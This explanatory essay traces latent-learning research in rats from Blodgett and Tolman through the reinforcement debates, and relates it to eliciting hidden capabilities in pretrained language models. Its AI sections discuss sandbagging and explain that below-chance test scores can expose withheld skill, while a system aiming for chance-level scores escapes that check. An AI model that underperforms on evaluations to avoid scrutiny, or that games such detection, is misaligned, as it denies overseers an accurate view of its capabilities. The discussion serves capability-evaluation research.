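# Latent learning in animals and hidden capabilities in pretrained AI models

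## What it means to learn something without showing it

Latent learning is learning that happens without reward and does not show in behavior until the learner has a goal that requires it. Psychologists established the effect with rats in mazes, beginning in 1929, and it is most closely associated with the American psychologist Edward Tolman. A similar problem has come up with language models, the programs behind chatbots. A model learns from an enormous amount of text before its developers train it for a particular job, and they then have to work out which skills it picked up, including skills that ordinary tests have not revealed.

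*Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015), a review of research on how people and animals learn, gives an everyday example. Someone moves to a new city, feels nervous about driving there, and takes the bus to work each day. The passenger learns the route by looking out of the window, but an observer couldn't tell, because riding the bus looks the same whether or not the passenger knows the way. When the passenger has to drive to work one morning, they show knowledge they had already gained over weeks of riding the bus.

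One successful drive proves little, though, because the route may be easy enough for anyone to find. To show that the rider learned it during the weeks on the bus, an experimenter needs to compare the rider with two other drivers. One has driven to the same office for the same number of weeks, with a reason to get the turns right from the start. The other arrived in the city last night. If the bus rider drives about as well as the practised driver and much better than the newcomer, the rider learned the route on the bus. If the rider does no better than the newcomer, and the two improve at the same pace over the following days, the useful learning began only when the rider needed to find the way.

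To test for latent learning, an experimenter generally exposes a group of learners to a situation without rewarding them, then introduces a goal. The experimenter compares their performance with that of a group rewarded throughout and a group with no earlier exposure. The first one or two attempts after the goal is introduced are the most informative, because every later attempt brings a reward that the learners can learn from.

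Soderstrom and Bjork's definition requires only that there be no "obvious" reinforcement. In animal psychology, reinforcement is an outcome that strengthens the behaviour it follows. The word "obvious" matters because an experimenter can leave out food or money, but it is much harder to guarantee that nothing in the situation was rewarding. The bus rider, for example, gets to work each morning, and that may be reinforcing.

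### Acquisition and expression

The bus rider gained the knowledge at one time and used it at another. Acquisition means gaining knowledge or a skill, and expression means showing it in behaviour. Soderstrom and Bjork draw much the same contrast between "learning", the relatively lasting change that supports later use, and "performance", which an observer can measure during practice or just after it. Theorists who agreed on little else made roughly the same distinction. Clark Hull separated the strength of a habit from the momentary readiness to act on it, and B. F. Skinner had a similar pair of terms for reflexes. In research on human memory, Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone separated what a person has stored from what the person can retrieve at a given moment.

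Because of this distinction, success is stronger evidence that a skill has been learned than failure is that it hasn't. Someone who drives the route without a mistake very probably knows it, although people sometimes make lucky guesses, and a language model can score well because its training text contained the test questions. Failure has far more possible explanations. The driver may be exhausted, may have misunderstood the destination, or may see no reason to bother. Showing a skill requires favourable conditions as well as the skill itself, so a poor performance shows only that at least one of these was missing. It becomes evidence that the skill is missing to the extent that the tester has ruled out the other explanations.

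The test can also be at fault. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, draw on the philosophy of human abilities to ask what a tester has to settle before a result means anything. Their example is a man named Kevin who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. The tester has to choose which vases to show Kevin and decide what counts as success. If the vases come from the Yuan dynasty instead, the result bears on the original claim only to the extent that Yuan and Ming vases are alike. Stated crudely, as they acknowledge, their proposal is that a machine learning model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks and take no position on whether models are agents. The proposal rightly treats a capability as a fact about what would happen under suitable conditions,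 and a single test samples only some of those conditions.

### Absent, not called for, withheld

Suppose an office asks three employees to drive a visitor in from a hotel at the far end of a bus line, and all three get lost. The first moved to the city last week and has never seen the bus route. The second has ridden the bus for months but doesn't think to follow its route, because nobody mentioned that the hotel is on that line. The third knows every turn and gets lost on purpose, hoping that nobody will ask again.

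Records of the three drives would look the same, but the newcomer lacks the skill, the bus rider has it but has had no call to use it, and the employee who would rather not drive has it but withholds it. The bus rider is the example of latent learning in the strict sense. The employees can be told apart by how they respond when the situation changes. If someone mentions that the hotel is on the bus line, the rider finds the way. The newcomer gets lost again, and the reluctant driver probably does too. Withholding is the hardest of the three to diagnose because the person has a reason to defeat the next test as well.

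Withheld knowledge can be detected from a test score in one circumstance. *Below-Chance Blindness*, a 2026 paper on language models, borrows the principle from clinical psychology, where examiners want to know whether a patient is feigning an impairment. It explains that someone who cannot answer a multiple-choice test will score at the level of chance, so someone who scores significantly lower must be using the right answers to avoid them. On a hundred questions with four options each, guessing gets about 25 right, and it gets ten or fewer right less than once in a thousand tests. But anyone who understands this can aim for 25, and that score cannot be distinguished from the score of someone who is guessing.

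### How developers make a language model

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text, where a piece is a word or part of one. A computer can produce whole answers by repeatedly picking a piece, adding it to the text and running the model again. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training adjusts these weights.

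The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of training. In pretraining, developers feed the network a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next piece. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not yet been trained to be an assistant. Given a question, it could plausibly continue with an answer, or with another question, as if the text were an exam.

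Everything after pretraining is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions paired with good answers, and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may reflect human preferences or a check with a definite result, such as whether code runs correctly. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications.

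A model in pretraining is like the bus rider in that nobody rewards it for translating a letter or solving an equation. If it becomes able to do these things, it does so because they help it predict text that contains letters and equations. The likeness is loose, however, because pretraining corrects the model on every piece of text. This gives the model a constant training signal, though not one aimed at the skill in question, while the bus rider had no such signal at all.

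The effect of a reward raises the same puzzle as the effect of a goal on the bus rider, and a little arithmetic makes it concrete. In many forms of reinforcement learning, developers add a penalty for straying far from the starting model. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, set out the ideal result of that trade-off:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

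Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the starting model answers a problem correctly once in a hundred attempts, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and β is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(5), or about 148. The odds rise from 1 to 99 to about 148 to 99, so the model is now right 60 percent of the time. This is a large gain on a test, but the model could already produce those right answers before training. If it had started out right once in a billion attempts, the same reward would have raised that to only about 148 in a billion.

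So neither a higher score after training nor the name of the method is enough to establish whether the training added a skill. Li and Liu note that fine-tuning can give a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself, for instance when the examples come from a stronger model. They also note that reinforcement learning can go beyond what the formula describes if it searches for answers outside the model's usual range.

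### Elicitation and sandbagging

Elicitation means bringing out a skill that a model already has. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from Redwood Research, describes two common methods. In the first, a tester changes the prompt (the text the model receives) and adds scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools or lets it work in several steps. In the second, the tester fine-tunes the model on the task. A latent capability is a skill that a model does not show under ordinary prompting but does show after a small intervention of this kind.

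The idea that a model has learned something without showing it makes sense only if the prompt and the tools are circumstances of the test rather than parts of the model. Harding and Sharadin argue that they are. They identify a language model with its core function, which turns a list of text pieces into scores for the next piece, and treat everything else as background conditions, including the rule for choosing a piece from the probabilities. A low test score then describes the model's performance under particular conditions, and the same weights may do far better under others.

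Teaching, by contrast, gives a model a skill it lacked. This distinction is hard to apply strictly, because a language model assigns at least a tiny probability to practically any string of text. In that sense it "could already" have written any proof or program, and nobody ever teaches a model anything. Li and Liu therefore ask what a model can produce in practice, with limited attempts, search and further training. They call this set of behaviours the model's accessible support. Making a behaviour in the set more reliable is elicitation, and enlarging the set is what they call capability creation. This seems the right solution, but it makes whether a skill counts as latent depend partly on how much effort the tester is willing to make.

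Sandbagging is strategic underperformance on an evaluation by a system that could do better. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as performing below one's capabilities on evaluations, "potentially to avoid further scrutiny or restrictions". Without that last clause, the definition would also cover a model that does poorly only because its prompt is badly written. A better prompt would fix that problem, but it may achieve nothing when the underperformance is strategic.

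### Why a few examples can be enough

When a model fails a test, someone has to decide what the failure implies for the people who will use or misuse the model. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that a latent capability and an absent one can start from the same score but differ in how much learning it takes to reach a good score. They use simplified models of learning to explain why.

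The question "What is 2 + 2?" has several correct replies, including "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". A model that can produce all of these lacks only the information about which kind of reply the tester wants, and one worked example may supply it without explaining addition. A learner that starts with *m* equally likely rules has log₂ *m* bits of uncertainty, or about 1.6 bits for three rules. An example that fits only one of the rules removes all of that uncertainty.

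Suppose instead that a skill consists of a hundred separate facts, that the learner knows none of them, and that each training example covers one at random. Early examples are nearly all new, but later ones mostly repeat earlier ones, so the learner needs about 519 examples on average to see every fact at least once. Real neural networks don't learn this neatly, and Donoway and colleagues offer both cases only as illustrations. Still, the cases show why a learner that only has to be pointed to a skill it already has can need far less training than one that has to acquire the skill. Researchers have since tried to measure this difference.

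According to *Bits That Count* (2026), a paper from the same line of research, a model that has a dangerous skill but hasn't received the right prompt poses a very different risk from one that lacks the skill. Someone with little money and a handful of examples might bring out the hidden skill, and this can happen after the developer has lost the chance to do anything about it. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Elicitation Game* that people have elicited previously latent capabilities from models, sometimes long after release.

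A tester can also overestimate what a model had already learned. Fine-tuning a model on enough examples may teach it the skill being tested, in which case a passing score is little evidence that the original model had that skill.

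## The first rat experiments, 1929–1948

Food motivates a hungry rat to run a maze correctly, but it may also teach the rat the route. Similarly, fine-tuning meant only to reveal a model's hidden skills can teach it new ones. The psychologists who first studied latent learning had to separate these two effects of a reward. Many of their colleagues did not make this distinction because they believed that animals learn only through rewards.

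### The law of effect and the telephone switchboard

That belief goes back to Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist who shut cats in latched boxes and timed their escapes. The cats got faster over many attempts. Thorndike explained this with the law of effect, which says that when a response brings satisfaction, its connection to the situation grows stronger, so the animal is more likely to repeat it next time. The law never won general agreement. Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, described psychologists as still arguing heatedly about reinforcement almost forty years after the law was first formally stated.

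The law of effect was part of a broader stimulus-response account of behaviour, which *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a later review, calls "the bedrock of psychology" in the first half of the twentieth century. In a typical experiment, a hungry rat goes into a maze once a day, wanders into blind alleys and eventually reaches a box of food. Over the following days it makes fewer wrong turns and gets faster, until it runs straight to the box. On the stimulus-response account, the sights, sounds and smells at each point in the maze, together with sensations from the rat's own body, trigger a particular movement. Training strengthens the connections that keep the rat on the true path and weakens those that lead it into blind alleys. Tolman compared the nervous system in this account to a telephone switchboard, with calls coming in from the sense organs and going out to the muscles.

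Stimulus-response theorists disagreed about what strengthens a connection. Some thought repetition was enough. A rat has to make every correct turn to reach the end of the maze, but it can skip any blind alley, so the correct turns get the most practice. Others followed the law of effect and thought a connection grows stronger when food, or relief from some other need, comes soon after the response. Learning without reward is a problem only for the theorists who relied on reward. To challenge those who relied on repetition, an experimenter would have to show that rats learn something other than the movements they practise.

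Tolman thought that both versions left out what happens inside the animal. *Place vs. Response Learning*, a history of the debate, repeats a former student's story that Tolman suggested in a lecture putting an O, for "organism", between the S and the R, and then changing the R to a B, for "behaviour", which produced the "SOB" theory. His more serious objection concerned how much the law of effect explains. According to *Edward Chace Tolman e o uso da aprendizagem latente e do reforçamento* (Santana and Borba, 2015), Tolman accepted that animals end up seeking food and avoiding shocks, but wanted a general theory of learning to cover the different ways they come to do so.

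### Blodgett's experiment

Hugh Blodgett, who coined the term "latent learning", published the first experiment on it in 1929 at the University of California, Berkeley, where Tolman worked. Three groups of rats ran a six-unit alley maze, a series of walled passages with blind alleys, once a day. The control group found food at the end from the first day. The second group found nothing there for six days and ate in their home cages about two hours after each run. From the seventh day on, they found food at the end of the maze. The third group went through the same procedure but first found food on the third day.

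Errors hardly fell while the rats found no food in the maze, but dropped sharply in the days just after they first found some.

A rat that first found food on day seven did so at the end of that day's run, so its wrong turns that day came before it had any new reason to avoid them. The first real test was the run on day eight, when the rat had eaten in the maze only once. If the rats had learned only from runs that ended in food, they should have improved about as much as the control rats did between their first and second days, which were also separated by a single meal. They improved far more, so they must have gained something from the earlier runs. The rats that first found food on day three showed a similar improvement after only two days without it.

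It is less certain that those earlier runs were free of reward, because the rats got out of the maze at the end of each one and were fed two hours later. Critics later emphasized possible rewards like these.

### Tolman and Honzik's larger maze

In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik published a replication with more rats and a harder maze. Honzik did the work, and Tolman later joked about getting some of the credit. The maze had 14 T-shaped units, and the rat had to turn left or right at each one. Doors and curtains kept it from seeing ahead, according to the University of Central Florida's *Psych in Real Life*.

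All the rats were hungry. The HR ("hungry and rewarded") rats found food at the end every day, while the HNR ("hungry and not rewarded") rats never found any. The HNR-R rats found none for the first ten days and then found food from day 11 onwards.

Ormrod (2007), in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, works out what should have happened if learning requires reinforcement. The HR rats should have improved steadily, and the HNR rats should not have improved at all. The HNR-R rats should have made no progress until day 11, then improved as gradually as the HR rats had in their first few days.

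The HR rats improved steadily, but Macmillan's textbook graph, *Latent learning of a maze*, shows that the HNR-R rats performed just as well on day 12, after one meal in the maze compared with the HR rats' eleven. Over the remaining days, the HNR-R rats even seemed to make slightly fewer errors. Ormrod concludes that they must have learned just as much as the HR rats during the first ten days. This may be a little too strong, since the meal on day 11 could also have taught them something, but it is hard to see how one meal could have taught them most of a 14-unit maze.

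Macmillan's *Latent Learning* describes a small improvement in the HNR rats, too, over 17 days. This counts against the view that learning requires reward, unless something other than food was rewarding them, such as getting out of the maze. Some of the HNR-R rats' learning before day 11 probably showed in the same slow improvement, so it was not completely hidden. The HNR group shows roughly how well the HNR-R rats would have done on day 12 if no food had appeared, so the large gap between the two groups on that day is the evidence for latent learning.

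Tolman proposed that reward mainly affects whether a rat uses what it has learned. If so, a worse reward could make a rat perform worse even when it has forgotten nothing. An experiment by M. H. Elliott, which Ormrod also describes, fits this well. One group of rats ran a maze for bran mash, which rats love, and another ran it for sunflower seeds, which they like much less. The bran mash group ran faster. On the tenth day Elliott switched that group to sunflower seeds. Once the rats discovered the change, they slowed down until they were slower than the rats that had always gotten seeds. Both groups were now running for the same food, so the food alone cannot explain the difference. Tolman thought the switched rats had come to expect something better.

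These experiments do not settle whether animals can learn with no reinforcement at all. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, criticises textbooks for presenting the experiments as unequivocal proof that they can. Ritchie (1964), one of Tolman's collaborators, makes a more careful claim in the memoir *Edward Chace Tolman*, that Tolman's work exposed ambiguities and confusions in the belief that learning requires rewards.

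### Food on the left, water on the right

Tolman thought the best demonstration of latent learning was probably one by Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt at the University of Iowa. When he described the experiment in 1948, they had published only an abstract, and he worked from a manuscript Spence had sent.

The maze was a Y, with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. Before each day's runs the rats ate and drank until they wanted no more, so they needed neither. After each run the experimenters moved the rat from the end box to a cage with other rats, which was apparently enough to keep the rats running. Each rat made four runs a day for a week, two to each side. Then the experimenters made half of the rats hungry and the other half thirsty. On the first run after this change, most of the rats in each group went to the side that had what they now needed.

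This is a stricter test than a sudden drop in errors, which a stimulus-response theorist could explain. Blodgett's maze had only one correct path, and the rats might have been slowly forming habits of turning the right way, either through repetition or because leaving the maze was mildly pleasant. On this explanation, they had little reason to hurry without food, so they moved slowly and wandered into blind alleys. Once they found food, they began to run, and their existing habits took them to the end. They had learned before they found food, but only a series of movements.

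The Y-maze result is much harder to explain this way. Each rat had made 14 runs to the left and 14 to the right, and every run had ended with the same mild reward, so the habits of turning left and right should have been about equally strong. Hunger might make a rat run faster, but greater effort alone would not make it favour one of two equally strong habits. The rats went in different directions depending on what they needed, so they must have learned something about which side had food and which had water.

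The experiment still involved a reward, since the rats went back to a cage with other rats after every run. But the reward was the same on both sides, so it cannot account for the difference between the groups. The result was a statistical tendency that some individual rats did not follow, and stimulus-response theorists later proposed more elaborate explanations of it.

### Tolman's cognitive maps

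Tolman brought these results together in his 1948 paper "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men". He argued that a rat's brain is more like a map control room than a telephone exchange. The brain lets in only some of the available stimuli and builds them into a tentative map of the surroundings, showing routes, paths and how places are related. Tolman called this a cognitive map and thought it determines what the animal finally does. In the Y-maze, the map would record food on the left and water on the right. A rat would use the same map to go left when hungry and right when thirsty.

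Later psychologists often read the paper as a break with behaviourism, the school that sought to explain animals and people through observable behaviour. Delmore disagrees in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, arguing that Tolman was continuing an old dispute among behaviourists. *Ambivalent Tolman* falls between these views, arguing that Tolman tried to repair behaviourism in his early work but wrote ambiguously enough to invite the later reading.

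The map theory doesn't imply that a rat learns everything it is exposed to. Tolman described an experiment by a doctoral student named Hudson, who gave rats an electric shock as they ate from a cup mounted on a striped pattern. One shock was usually enough to make them withdraw from the pattern or pile sawdust over it when he put them back in the cage days or even weeks later. Hudson noticed that the rats often seemed to look around just after the shock, as if to see what had hit them. So in another version the lights went out at the moment of the shock, and the pattern and cup dropped out of sight before the lights came back on. The next day, many of these rats showed no fear of the pattern, although it had been in front of them when the shock came. Some avoided other parts of the cage and some avoided nothing. These rats seem to have needed a chance to look at the pattern after the shock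 to learn to avoid it.

A rat also has to find out what the experimenter wants. In some of Tolman's experiments, rats had to choose between two doors of different shades, and they often looked back and forth before they chose. They did this more when the choice was easy, such as white against black, whereas people do it more when a choice is difficult. Tolman's explanation was that people start with instructions, while a rat has to discover that the shade of the door matters and its position does not. The bigger the difference in shade, the sooner the rat learns this and starts comparing the doors.

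A further experiment by Tolman's colleague Minium, with six rats, supported this. Early in training, the rats looked back and forth more on the easier problems. Once they had mastered the problems, they did so more on the harder ones, as people do. Tolman concluded that rats in such experiments are mostly learning what the instructions are. The language model asked "What is 2 + 2?" similarly had to infer what the task was.

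### Strip maps, comprehensive maps and the shortcut

Tolman distinguished narrow "strip maps" from broad "comprehensive maps." A strip map connects the animal's position to the goal by a single path. A comprehensive map covers a wider area, so the animal can still find its way if it starts somewhere else or the usual route is closed. Rats with either kind of map could run a familiar maze equally well, and the difference would appear only when the maze or starting point changed. Tolman acknowledged that the latent learning experiments do not show how broad a rat's map is.

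Suppose the way to the food is three metres north and then four metres east. If someone blocks the first passage, a rat that has learned only to go straight ahead and then turn right won't know which other path to take. But a rat that has learned where the food is relative to the starting point could head straight for it, five metres away and about 53 degrees east of north, along a path it has never taken.

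The psychologist Karl Lashley had already reported in 1929 that a couple of rats, having learned a maze, pushed back the cover near the start, climbed out and ran across the top to the food. Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish published a proper test of such shortcuts in 1946. Their rats crossed a round table, entered a walled alley on the far side and followed a roundabout path to a box of food. They made three runs a night for four nights, and by the end they ran the route without hesitation. The experimenters then blocked the alley and added new paths that fanned out from the table.

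The rats ran into the alley as usual, found it blocked and came back to the table. They went a few inches into most of the new paths before each rat chose one and ran to the end of it. The most popular choice by far was path 6, which ended about four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. The only other path that many rats chose was path 1, which led at a right angle towards the side of the room where the food had been. Few rats chose the paths on either side of the blocked alley, although, as Ormrod explains, a stimulus-response theorist would expect them to, because those paths were most like the one they had learned.

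These rats had found food on every training run, so the experiment tested what they had learned, not latent learning in the strict sense. The result counts against both reward and repetition as explanations, because neither could have strengthened a habit of running down path 6, where the rats had never been. But it is weaker evidence for a map than it first appears. A lamp shone along the last stretch of the route during training, so the rats may have learned to steer by it, and *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* reports that several later studies failed to reproduce the finding. The 1946 paper discussed an "expectancy theory", in which rats learn to expect food at a particular place, and did not mention cognitive maps.

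Ritchie then ran a harder version alone. Fifty rats learned to run across the table to a T-shaped junction, where half found food at one end and half at the other. After 20 runs over seven days, Ritchie turned the table and the starting path around, so that the rats set off from the opposite side. He again replaced the old route with a fan of paths. Within seven minutes, 42 of the rats had chosen a path and run to the end. They tended to choose paths that led straight towards the side of the room where they had found food, but not paths that pointed at the exact spot. Tolman took this to mean that their maps were accurate about the side of the room but not the precise location, and so were at least broader than a strip.

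### What narrows a map

Tolman listed four things that seem to produce narrow maps: brain damage, too few cues in the surroundings, too much repetition of the original path, and too much motivation or frustration. He gave little of the evidence, but mentioned that rats with very strong motivation during their first training have trouble relearning when the correct path changes. Even after they relearn, an electric shock tends to send them back to the old path.

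If Tolman was right, a reward could make a rat use what it knows while limiting what it learns. This might help explain why the HNR-R rats, which had spent ten days wandering the maze with no food to hurry them, eventually seemed to make fewer errors than the rats that had found food from the start. But the difference was small, and Tolman and Honzik did not design their experiment to test this explanation.

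Tolman was mainly interested in what the fourth condition might mean for people, and suggested that strong motivation and frustration narrow human maps too. On this view, a person under great strain may fall back on childish behaviour, or blame outsiders for troubles they did not cause. Tolman called the argument "brief, cavalier, and dogmatic", and part of the evidence was a story in *Time* magazine about a widow who started dressing too young for her age and competing for her daughters' boyfriends.

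## The dispute over what the rats had learned, 1940s–1950s

Psychologists who explained learning by reinforcement agreed with Tolman that errors dropped suddenly once food appeared, but they thought they could account for this without a cognitive map. Their leading figures were Clark Hull at Yale and Kenneth Spence, whose Y-maze experiment had impressed Tolman. Sharp (2024), in *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, explains that Hull wanted psychology to rank with the physical sciences and hoped to calculate the exact probability of each response on each trial.

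Hull had a good reason to distrust cognitive maps, because saying that a rat turns left because it knows where the food is doesn't explain how that knowledge moves the rat's legs. *Place vs. Response Learning* recounts that he advised psychologists to picture an animal as a self-maintaining robot, so that they would not credit it with human thoughts. Tolman objected instead to reinforcement. In the autobiography that Ritchie reprints, he accepted that motivation matters to learning, but wrote that in Thorndike's theory pleasantness was simply shot at the animal "as from a squirt gun". He could not see how pleasure that comes after an action could strengthen the right connections.

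### Rewards that nobody had counted

In Blodgett's experiment, removal from the maze seems more likely than a meal two hours later to have acted as a reward, since an animal may well be relieved to leave a strange, enclosed place. Tolman himself described the return to a cage in the Y-maze experiment as a very mild reward.

A mild reward could have taught the rats a lot. Correct turns lead to the exit and blind alleys delay reaching it, so each run would strengthen the correct turns a little more. That would explain the slight improvement in Tolman and Honzik's unfed rats. *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, Philip Jensen's 1957 doctoral thesis at Michigan State University, reports that rats in Reynolds's later repetition of Blodgett's experiment also improved before any food appeared. Rats can start avoiding blind alleys in as little as fifteen minutes.

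Experimenters could deal with the removal problem by letting rats wander freely. In this design, associated with Buxton and Haney, the rats explore the maze for hours and the experimenter lifts them out wherever they are, so that removal does not favour any route. When food appears later, these rats generally make fewer errors than rats that have never seen the maze, so removal from the goal box can't be the whole explanation.

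Karn and Munn compared five groups of rats. One group explored the maze in trials that always ended at the empty spot where food would later be, while two others only got used to confinement. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) cites their experiment as evidence that the design of the initial exposure significantly affects how rats later learn about a reward.

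Exploration might itself be rewarding. Rats in simple mazes tend to alternate between the arms, whether or not they are hungry or the arms contain food. If a new stretch of alley interests a rat and a dead end bores it, exploring a maze will teach it to avoid dead ends.

Philip Jensen tested a version of this idea. Rats explored a maze for six hours over two days, while control rats spent the same time in a smaller one. Both groups then made 16 runs for food. In the first experiment, the explorers' maze had blind alleys, and they did better than the controls. In the second, blocks kept the explorers on the correct path and out of the blind alleys. After the blocks were removed, these rats did no better than the controls. In the third, the maze was an open honeycomb with no blind alleys, and exploring it gave no advantage either.

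Philip Jensen concluded that the rats had learned to avoid blind alleys, and that the third result was a difficulty for Tolman. That result is weak evidence, because the second experiment had only 21 rats, divided between two groups, and could easily have missed a real difference. An open honeycomb also has so many routes to the food that knowing the layout may not help much.

The larger problem is that anyone can defend the law of effect by proposing another hidden reward. If relief, company and curiosity all count as reinforcement, and the only evidence that they were present is that the rat learned something, no experiment can disprove the law. Meehl, an American psychologist who wrote on this circularity, quotes a passage that partly resolves it by proposing that a stimulus that is reinforcing in one situation, such as food, will also be reinforcing in others. If critics of latent learning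 think removal from a maze is a reward, they should therefore be able to use it to teach a rat something else, such as which of two doors to choose.

### How one meal could reduce errors without a map

Even if the rats had received a hidden reward, reinforcement theorists had to explain why errors fell so suddenly. In Hull's 1943 theory, the tendency to make a response was drive multiplied by habit strength, or D × H. Drive is a state such as hunger, and habit strength is what the animal has learned. Hull assumed that a larger reward built a stronger habit, and habits take many trials to change.

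This did not fit the way rats react to a new reward. Elliott's rats slowed down soon after they found sunflower seeds in place of bran mash. Rats also speed up quickly when an experimenter gives them more food, which psychologists call the Crespi effect. *Kenneth Spence*, a page from the University of Texas at El Paso, explains that Hull later added incentive, K, for the value the animal places on the outcome. The tendency to respond became D × H × K, so reward could now change performance at once without changing the habit. This is very close to Tolman's view, and *Hull, Clark L*, an encyclopedia entry, lists Tolman's distinction between learning and performance among the ideas Hull drew on.

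Some invented numbers show how the formula produces a sudden drop in errors. Suppose that ten days of mild reward have given the correct turn at each junction a habit strength of 0.30 and the wrong turn 0.25. Drive is 1 and incentive is 0.1 when there is no food, so the tendencies to make the correct and wrong turns are 0.030 and 0.025. Hull also assumed that these tendencies fluctuate at random. If the difference between them varies with a standard deviation of 0.04, the rat turns correctly about 55 percent of the time and makes about six errors in a maze of 14 units.

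Then the rat finds food, and incentive rises to 1. The rat's habits stay the same, but the tendencies become 0.30 and 0.25. The random fluctuations are no larger than before, so the rat now turns the right way about 89 percent of the time and makes one or two errors.

Meehl and his colleague Kenneth MacCorquodale offered a similar explanation, which Philip Jensen considered the best from reinforcement theorists. In their account, when the rat eats in the goal box, it comes to associate the sights and smells of the maze with food. The next day, those sights and smells arouse a food drive on top of ordinary hunger, and the combined drive magnifies whatever small preference the rat already had for the correct turns.

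Both explanations work only if that preference exists before the food appears, because multiplying two equal habits by the same number leaves them equal. The long mazes probably met this condition, but the Y-maze did not, because the rats had practised both turns equally.

Spence also added drive and incentive together instead of multiplying them, and he let habits of this kind grow through repetition alone. He therefore no longer claimed that rats need a reward to learn a turn. He still denied that they learn a map, but he had moved most of the way to Tolman's position on whether learning requires reinforcement.

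### The anticipatory goal response

To explain the Y-maze results, the reinforcement theorists needed a mechanism that could make the left arm more attractive to a hungry rat and the right arm more attractive to a thirsty one. Hull had already proposed a candidate, the fractional anticipatory goal response.

A rat that reaches food chews, swallows and salivates. It can make small parts of this response, such as salivating or moving its jaw, without food. These become conditioned to the sights and smells just before the food, and then to earlier places in the maze with similar sights and smells. After some training, the rat begins to make faint eating movements at the junction. The movements produce sensations, which can guide the next turn like any other stimulus. Spence treated the strength of this anticipatory response as the source of incentive.

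In the Y-maze, a rat with no appetite still saw food at the end of the left arm. Because it had eaten many times before, the sight could have prompted slight chewing movements, which it came to associate with that arm. Seeing water at the end of the right arm could likewise have prompted slight drinking movements, which it came to associate with that side. Hunger had accompanied eating all the rat's life, so when the experimenters made it hungry, both hunger and the sight of the left arm would prompt the eating movements. This anticipatory response would be stronger on the left, giving the rat a stronger incentive to go there.

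This works, but it makes the anticipatory response much like an expectation. The response occurs before the food, differs from one kind of outcome to another and depends on which way the rat is facing. UTEP's *Clark Hull* points out that "turning right will lead to a reward" is naturally interpreted as an expectation, and Hull's mechanism was meant to serve the same purpose using stimuli and responses. The remaining disagreement was mostly about whether the expectation was a movement of the mouth or something in the brain. An experimenter could in principle measure the movement, but in the maze experiments theorists generally inferred it from the running it was supposed to explain.

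### Thirsty rats that passed food

Experimenters also tried a harder version of the Y-maze test. They made rats thirsty during training, so the rats worked for water and passed food they didn't need. Then the experimenters made the rats hungry and watched where they went. If rats build maps of everything around them, the hungry rats should go to the food.

Spence and Lippitt published one such experiment in 1946, in which they trained thirsty rats in a Y-maze with water in one arm and food in the other. When the rats became hungry, they kept going to the side where they had found water. Using the same kind of maze, Spence and Lippitt had therefore found evidence of latent learning in rats trained when they were neither hungry nor thirsty, but not in rats trained when they were thirsty.

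The failure has several possible explanations. The rats may have learned nothing about the food, as a simple reinforcement theory would predict. They may have known where it was but turned towards the water anyway out of strong habit. Or their thirst may have kept them from noticing the food. Tolman could easily adopt this last explanation, since he thought strong motivation narrows an animal's map. But because his theory otherwise predicted that the rats would learn about the food, he needed to specify in advance how much thirst would prevent this, and he never did.

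Comparing these rats with others that had found the second arm empty would help show whether the first group knew about the food they had passed. If they knew about it but were following an old habit, they should give up the habit sooner than the others.

Other laboratories used different experimental setups and got different results. By 1957 Philip Jensen was calling the findings from such experiments "highly contradictory and as yet unsystematized".

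### Thistlethwaite's review

Donald Thistlethwaite, who sided with Tolman, tried to put this literature in order in 1951. His review listed 76 references, and at least 30 more studies appeared over the next six years. He sorted the experiments into four classes. Philip Jensen's thesis describes them and how their results stood in 1957:

| Design | Before the test | What changes | Results by 1957 |
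|---|---|---|---|
| Blodgett | Runs through the maze without food | Food appears at the end | Mostly positive, with some dissent |
| Buxton–Haney | Free exploration | Food appears in the maze | The most consistent, and mostly positive |
| Satiated rats | Runs past food or water that the rats do not need | The rats become hungry or thirsty | Contradictory |
| Irrelevant incentive | Hungry or thirsty rats pass something they do not need | The rats' need changes | Contradictory |

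The results were a problem for Tolman's side because latent learning appeared most reliably in the first two designs, where small habits and a sudden rise in incentive could also explain it. It appeared least reliably in the last two, which better distinguished the theories. Howard Kendler and Irving Maltzman replied to Thistlethwaite in 1952 on behalf of the stimulus-response theorists, and Thistlethwaite answered both.

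Blodgett's design also has a problem that a larger sample could not solve. A rat fed in the maze from the first day differs from an unfed rat in other ways besides what it has learned about the route, such as how hungry it is when it runs. An experimenter could keep the control rats in a small enclosure until the test, but then they would lack practice in travelling through a maze. If they practised in a different maze, they might learn turns that interfered with the new route. Philip Jensen therefore preferred free exploration, where the controls can explore another maze for the same amount of time.

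### Tolman's theory as a set of rules

Hull's supporters complained that Tolman had never said exactly what a map was. Sharp describes the charge that the idea was circular, since a cognitive map was defined as whatever made flexible behaviour possible, and that behaviour was also the evidence for the map. Tolman's supporters found the same fault in appeals to hidden rewards. Expectancy theorists admitted in print that their first formulations had been rough and that many of their statements sounded much like their opponents'.

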